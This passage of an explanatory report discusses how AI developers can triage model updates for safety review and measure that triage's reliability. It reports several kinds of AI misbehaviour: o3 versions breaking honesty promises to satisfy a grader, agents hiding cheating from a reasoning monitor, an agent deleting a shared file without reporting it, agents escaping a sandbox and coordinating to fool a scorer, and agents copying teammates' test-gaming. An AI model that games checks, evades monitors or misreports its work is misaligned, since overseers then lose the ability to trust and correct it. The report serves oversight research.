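Training can also make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, then gave them a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing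 the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the one people used. The trend also appeared more on some tasks than others. But if a developer made the triage score part of the training reward, the model could learn to satisfy the triage model instead of becoming safer. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

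The obvious remedy is never to use triage scores in training, whether as a reward or to choose between training runs, and there is good evidence for it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. Once researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but no longer revealed it in their reasoning, so the monitor stopped detecting it.

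Hiding the scores from engineers is harder than hiding them from training software. If triage flags an update, engineers need to know why, and the explanation will influence their next attempt. A developer can tell them which fault triage found but withhold the score and how close it was to the threshold, then test the repaired version on requests the engineers have not seen.

### When agents prepare the updates

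AI agents that write an update can also run its tests and fill in its change record, so their honesty affects the evidence used for triage. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the tracker's scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

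The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) and Faisal report the figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
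| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little because Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. It keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data, a sensible precaution for triage tests too.

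Even a low rate matters if preparing an update takes many steps. If an agent had a 4.1% chance of cheating on each task, independently of the others, it would have a 57% chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks. At 0.8% per task, the chance would be 15%. These figures may be too high, because many real tasks offer less opportunity to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. But detectors also miss some cheating. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests, treats its rates as lower bounds for this reason.

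Agents have already tried to deceive an automatic scorer. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the test, and they could report the fault instead. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

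The word "accepted" caused much of the copying, but rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. In another, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record included an audit's reversal of the acceptance and a penalty for the cheat's author.

This is a reason to hide the log of past triage verdicts from the agents that prepare updates. Auditors need the log to detect resubmissions, but an agent could treat each false clearance as an example to follow. Telling agents the clearance rule may also encourage cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such statement. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes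 hidden tests.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. When one teammate had cheated and the record showed no verdict, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted. An agent's objection to an update should therefore reach reviewers before triage gives its verdict.

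The results may not apply to every model or every kind of work. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A developer would have to test its own agents in the setting where they prepare updates, with the shared records they would see there.

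## How could anyone tell whether triage is good enough?

Triage is good enough if it lets through no more harmful updates than the developer's other realistic ways of using the same reviewers. The comparison is simple arithmetic once the developer knows how reliable each step is. But recall is hard to measure, because a developer that makes a few hundred updates a year, few of them harmful, gathers evidence slowly.

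### Expected harmful releases

Suppose a developer makes N updates a year and a share b of them are harmful. Triage sends a share r of the harmful ones to full review, which catches a share h of them. The others go to light review, which catches a share l. The expected number of harmful updates that reach users each year is

Nb[ r(1 − h) + (1 − r)(1 − l) ]

For an invented example, let N be 400, b 2%, r 60%, h 80% and l 30%. Eight updates a year are then harmful. Triage sends 4.8 of them to full review, which misses about 1, and 3.2 to light review, which misses about 2.2. In total, 3.2 harmful updates a year reach users. If every update got a full review of the same quality, the figure would be 1.6. (Light review sees only harmful updates that triage has already missed, so correlated misses would lower l and make the total worse.)

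Triage also frees reviewers' time, which could make the remaining full reviews better. Let h₀ be the share of harmful updates that full review catches when every update gets one, and h₁ the share it catches when only flagged updates do. Triage then matches universal full review at a recall of

r* = (h₀ − l)/(h₁ − l)

If the extra time raises h from 80% to 95%, r* is 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. If the extra time doesn't improve full reviews at all, r* is 100%, so triage can never do better than universal review. A recall of 77% is demanding. In the example Adams and colleagues give for Meta's risk score, recall is 60%, though the score flags only 10% of changes.

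At a triage recall of 60%, raising the share of harmful updates that full review catches (h) to 95% cuts harmful releases from 3.2 to 2.5 a year. Raising the share that light review catches (l) from 30% to 50% instead cuts them to 2.6, and may be easier.

### What to compare triage with

The developer may not be able to give every update a full review. At 20 working days each, 400 full reviews a year would mean about 35 in progress at any time. If the developer can manage only 80 a year, triage should be compared with other ways of allocating those 80 reviews.

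| What the developer does | Full reviews a year | Harmful releases a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light review for every update | 0 | 5.6 |
| Full review for 80 updates picked at random | 80 | 4.8 |
| Triage with 60% recall | 80 | 3.2 |
| The same triage, with full reviews that catch 95% | 80 | 2.5 |
| Full review for every update | 400 | 1.6 |

The developer could also spread the same staff time over 400 hurried reviews. Triage and the two kinds of review together catch 60% of the harmful updates in this example, so hurried reviews would do better only if they caught more than 60% in a fifth of the usual time. This is conceivable, since reviewers probably find the most obvious faults on the first day, but nobody appears to have measured it.

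A third possibility is to release less often. The developer could group its 400 updates into 80 batches of five and give each batch a full review. The result would be close to the last row of the table, provided that reviewers find a fault in a batch as easily as in a single update. Users would wait longer for improvements, one bad update would hold up four good ones, and urgent safety fixes would need a separate route. Still, when a developer says it can't review every update, it often means it can't do so at its current pace of releases, which it chose.

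### Why the developer's records flatter triage

A developer cannot calculate triage's recall, the share of harmful updates it sends to full review, from its own records alone. A full review usually reveals whether an update is harmful, but the updates that triage clears don't get one, so the records don't show how many harmful updates triage missed.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls testing an AI system on a lender's old applications. The records showed whether borrowers had repaid the loans that loan officers approved, but there was no repayment record for applications that the officers had refused and the AI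 would have approved.

In the example above, the developer makes 2,000 updates over five years, 40 of them harmful. Triage sends 24 of the harmful updates to full review, which catches 19. It clears the other 16, and light review catches 5 of those. Suppose nobody ever traces later harm to the updates that got through. The developer then knows of only 24 harmful updates, 19 of which triage had flagged, and calculates a recall of 79% when the true figure is 60%. A worse light review would make triage look even better, with a calculated recall of 100% if light review caught nothing.

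Even when every outcome is known, a triage system's overall accuracy can hide how often it clears harmful cases. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a system that decided which lung-cancer patients needed a human review. Of the 123 patients, 28 died within two years. Adjusting the system for the lower death rate in this group cut the share of patients sent to review from 100% to 42.5%, while a standard measure of reliability barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the adjusted system cleared 39% of the patients who died. Reporting results separately for harmful model updates would guard against the same problem.

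Lakkaraju and her colleagues offer a partial remedy called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. The most lenient judge's cases have the most complete outcomes, so researchers can use them to test what would happen if an algorithm detained more people. A developer could similarly test a triage model on the updates handled by the reviewer who sent the most to full review. This requires reviewers who differ in caution but receive similar updates, and the developer would still learn nothing about updates that even the most cautious reviewer cleared.

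### Random audits

The most direct remedy is for the developer to give a full review to a random sample of cleared updates. The sample has to be random because auditors who pick the updates that worry them may find more faults, but they can't estimate how many remain in the rest.

If a share c of cleared updates is harmful and audits never miss a fault, the chance that n audits all come back clean is (1 − c)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three, under which a developer with n clean audits can be 95% confident that c is below about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. A developer needs 600 clean audits to show that fewer than 0.5% of cleared updates are harmful.

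Real audits miss things, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a report of zero side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an audit catches a share a of harmful updates, the number needed is about

n = 3/(ca)

With a at 80%, the developer needs 750 clean audits.

The developer in the example clears 320 updates a year. If it audited all of them, it would reach 600 audits in nearly two years and 750 in more than two, but every update would again get a full review. If it audited 10%, it would reach 600 in about 19 years and 750 in about 23, and the 32 audits a year would still add 40% to its 80 full reviews. The large companies each publish about 21 updates a year, so a company that made no others would need 28 years to reach 600 audits even if it audited every update.

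Several things make the position worse:

- A good system can easily fail. If only 0.1% of cleared updates were harmful, 600 perfect audits would still have a 45% chance of finding at least one. A test that allows for one harmful update needs about 950 audits.
- Related updates provide less evidence than independent ones, just as judges with correlated errors are worth fewer votes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same correction to safety tests. With it, 600 audits that covered 60 families of ten similar adapters, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, would be worth about 316.
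- Evidence goes out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits cannot guarantee the current risk unless someone sets a limit on how much that risk may have changed. If the developer allows for a rise of 0.25 percentage points since the audits, a 0.5% limit takes about 1,200 clean audits instead of 600.

Random audits work well in Deng's own subject, online-payment fraud. In simulations on payment data, a fraud system approved some transactions automatically, and analysts audited a random sample of those. When they audited 5%, they had to review 27.0% of all transactions, because the audits produced too little evidence to automate more. At 10%, their total workload fell to 23.2%, but at 30% it rose to 37.6% because the audits took so much time. One decision to automate was based on 6,643 audits that were about 15 days old on average.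 An AI developer doing 32 audits a year would need about 200 years to collect that many.

A small audit programme is still worthwhile because it can detect a severe failure of triage. If 10% of cleared updates were harmful, 32 audits would have a 93% chance of finding at least one, even if each audit caught only 80% of faults. The developer can learn more from the same effort by auditing riskier types of update more often, as long as it records each update's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. For example, if it audits 25% of cleared adapters, each harmful adapter it finds represents about four harmful adapters among all those cleared.

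### Planted faults and old updates

A developer can also measure recall with the deliberately harmful updates described earlier. It might train adapters on insecure code or delete a safety instruction from a system prompt, then submit these updates through the normal queue while blocking their release. Triage would have to flag at least 85 of 100 such updates for the developer to conclude with 95% confidence that recall on these kinds of faults exceeds 77%. The test could take only weeks. The developer could also estimate l and h by sending some of the planted updates to light and full review.

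Kaur calls this kind of test a positive control, and notes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. False alarms also matter. In the running example, triage flags 60% of harmful updates and 19% of harmless ones, so clearing an update only halves the chance that it is harmful, from 2% to 1%.

Planted faults measure recall only for the kinds of problems that testers thought to plant. They also have to look like ordinary work. If the change record shows that the adapter was trained on insecure code, the test is too easy. As with the software-change tools, a high score on artificial cases probably overestimates performance on real ones.

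Past updates contain natural faults, so a developer can test the triage model by hiding everything that happened after the release decision and asking it to sort the old updates again. D'Amour points out that this works for an AI system but not for human decision-makers, because nobody can rerun their earlier decisions under different conditions. However, a language model may recognise a famous failure, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o, from its training data. There are also few known harmful updates to test on, which makes the results imprecise. If triage flags eight of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 44% to 97%.

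Many past updates have no reliable outcome, but a developer that keeps the old versions can audit them later with better tests. It needs to keep the complete systems, because logs alone may not be enough. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model behind an agent, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so they could not use the old logs to estimate how much harm it would do. Saved states worked much better in the safety-gate experiment described earlier. Reruns from those states predicted harm rates of 27.9% and 15.8% for the two gates, and the live rates were 28.8% and 16.5%.

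### Shadow running

In shadow running, the triage model classifies every new update as needing full review or not, while people still make the decisions. Suppose people and the model each pick 80 of 400 updates for full review, with 50 in common.

| | Model would flag | Model would clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People send to full review | 50 | 30 |
| People send to light review | 30 | 290 |

The 30 updates in the top right are the most valuable. They get a full review anyway, so the developer needs no extra reviews to learn whether the model would have cleared anything harmful. The 30 in the bottom left need extra full reviews to show whether the model caught something that people missed. Both people and the model would clear the remaining 290, so only random audits can reveal whether any are harmful. Without audits, as D'Amour explains for the loan example, records of this kind can only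 set bounds on how well the new system performs.

Here too, people should make their own judgement before they see the model's. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that sometimes withheld predictions it was likely to get wrong. Withholding them reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but the clinicians missed more conditions. Apparently, even a withheld prediction can influence someone who is supposed to judge independently.

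A developer could run a trial that randomly assigns updates to people working with or without the model's advice. Both groups should contain about the same share of harmful updates, so the group whose full reviews uncover more has the higher recall, even though nobody knows what either group missed. But with 400 updates a year, each group would contain only about four harmful ones, so the trial would have to run for many years unless the difference were enormous.

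### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Risk-control methods choose the triage threshold from labelled past cases and guarantee a limit on the average error. The best known is conformal risk control, from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). *CRC-Router* (2026) uses it to decide whether a medical AI system should accept its own finding or pass the case to a person. There, it limits "wrong accepts", which are findings that are both accepted and incorrect. The equivalent in triage is an update that is both harmful and cleared.

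Let λ be how cautious triage is, so that a higher λ flags more updates. For n past updates with known outcomes, let F(λ) be the number of harmful ones that triage would have cleared. The developer picks the lowest λ for which

[ F(λ) + 1 ]/(n + 1) ≤ α

The chance that the next update is harmful and cleared is then at most α. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next update is a false clearance. If the developer has 399 labelled updates, eight of them harmful, and sets α at 0.5%, F can be at most 1, so triage must flag at least seven of the eight. With fewer than 199 labelled updates at the same α, no threshold would qualify and everything would go to full review.

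This method gives a weaker guarantee than 600 clean audits, though it looks easier. It limits the share of *all* updates that are harmful and cleared, which is low anyway if harmful updates are rare. It limits that share only on average over many possible sets of past updates, so one developer's threshold could be worse. The developer also has to know all 399 outcomes, which means giving every update a full review for about a year.

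A developer could ask for a guarantee about harmful updates alone, for example that triage flags at least 90% of them on average. Li and colleagues show that this guarantee requires at least nine known harmful cases, since with fewer their method never clears any update. If 2% of updates are harmful, the developer would have to review about 650 to have a 90% chance of finding nine harmful ones, even if full review caught every one.

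The most doubtful assumption is exchangeability, which means that the past updates and the next one are so alike statistically that their order carries no information. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, states this requirement formally. Model updates rarely meet it because developers adopt new training methods, teams learn what triage flags, and each update builds on earlier ones.

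The guarantee can fail if the assumption is broken. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* first tested simple thresholds without a statistical correction. On one data set, these thresholds exceeded their error limit in 20% to 68% of random trials, whereas corrected thresholds were allowed to exceed it in at most 10%.

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) set them on three simulated groups of cases and tested them on three others. They exceeded it between 19% and 37% of the time (95% confidence interval).

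*CRC-Screen* (2026), which screens DNA orders for hazardous sequences, found a similar weakness when sequences came from biological families missing from its past cases. For those sequences, the guarantee needs a correction for the difference between old and new cases, measured from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The differences ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, so a correction that large would far exceed a 0.5% (0.005) limit. A new generation of models could have the same effect in triage.

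Running more tests on each update doesn't solve the shortage of updates. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which certifies control programs for industrial processes, treats each program as one case, however many trial runs it gets. Similarly, testing one update with 10,000 questions reveals a lot about that update but provides only one example of whether triage sorts updates correctly.

### How severity changes the threshold

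So far, every harmful update has counted the same. Suppose that seven of the eight harmful updates each do one unit of harm and the eighth does 100. A triage model that catches the seven and misses the eighth has a recall of 88% but misses 93% of the harm. Deng found a similar gap in one set of card payments. Among automatically approved transactions, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions.

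The earlier threshold for full review, R/H, already accounts for severity, since R is the extra cost of the review and H is the harm it would prevent. The ratios in this table are invented.

| Possible harm | H/R | Full review if the risk exceeds | Clean audits needed to show that cleared updates are below this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly worse answers | 10 | 10% | 30 |
| Bad advice to many users | 50 | 2% | 150 |
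| Weaker protection for people in crisis | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Loss of a safeguard against biological weapons | 100,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

A developer with 320 cleared updates a year could collect the evidence for the first two rows. The third would take more than nine years even if the developer audited every cleared update, and the fourth is not feasible. A triage model might give an update a risk score of 0.001%, but nobody could check whether such scores were right.

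Updates that could cause the worst harms should therefore always get a full review, whatever their score. These probably include changes to safeguards against mass-casualty weapons, new access to money or private data, and any kind of update that is new to the triage model. Duan recommends a similar default on a smaller scale, with developers rechecking their probes after all fine-tuning and using predictions only to decide which probes to check first.

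If 40 of the 400 updates fall into these categories, they take up half of the 80 full reviews, and triage can flag only 40 of the other 360 updates. Its recall on those will probably fall, so the developer would accept more mild failures in exchange for fewer catastrophic ones.
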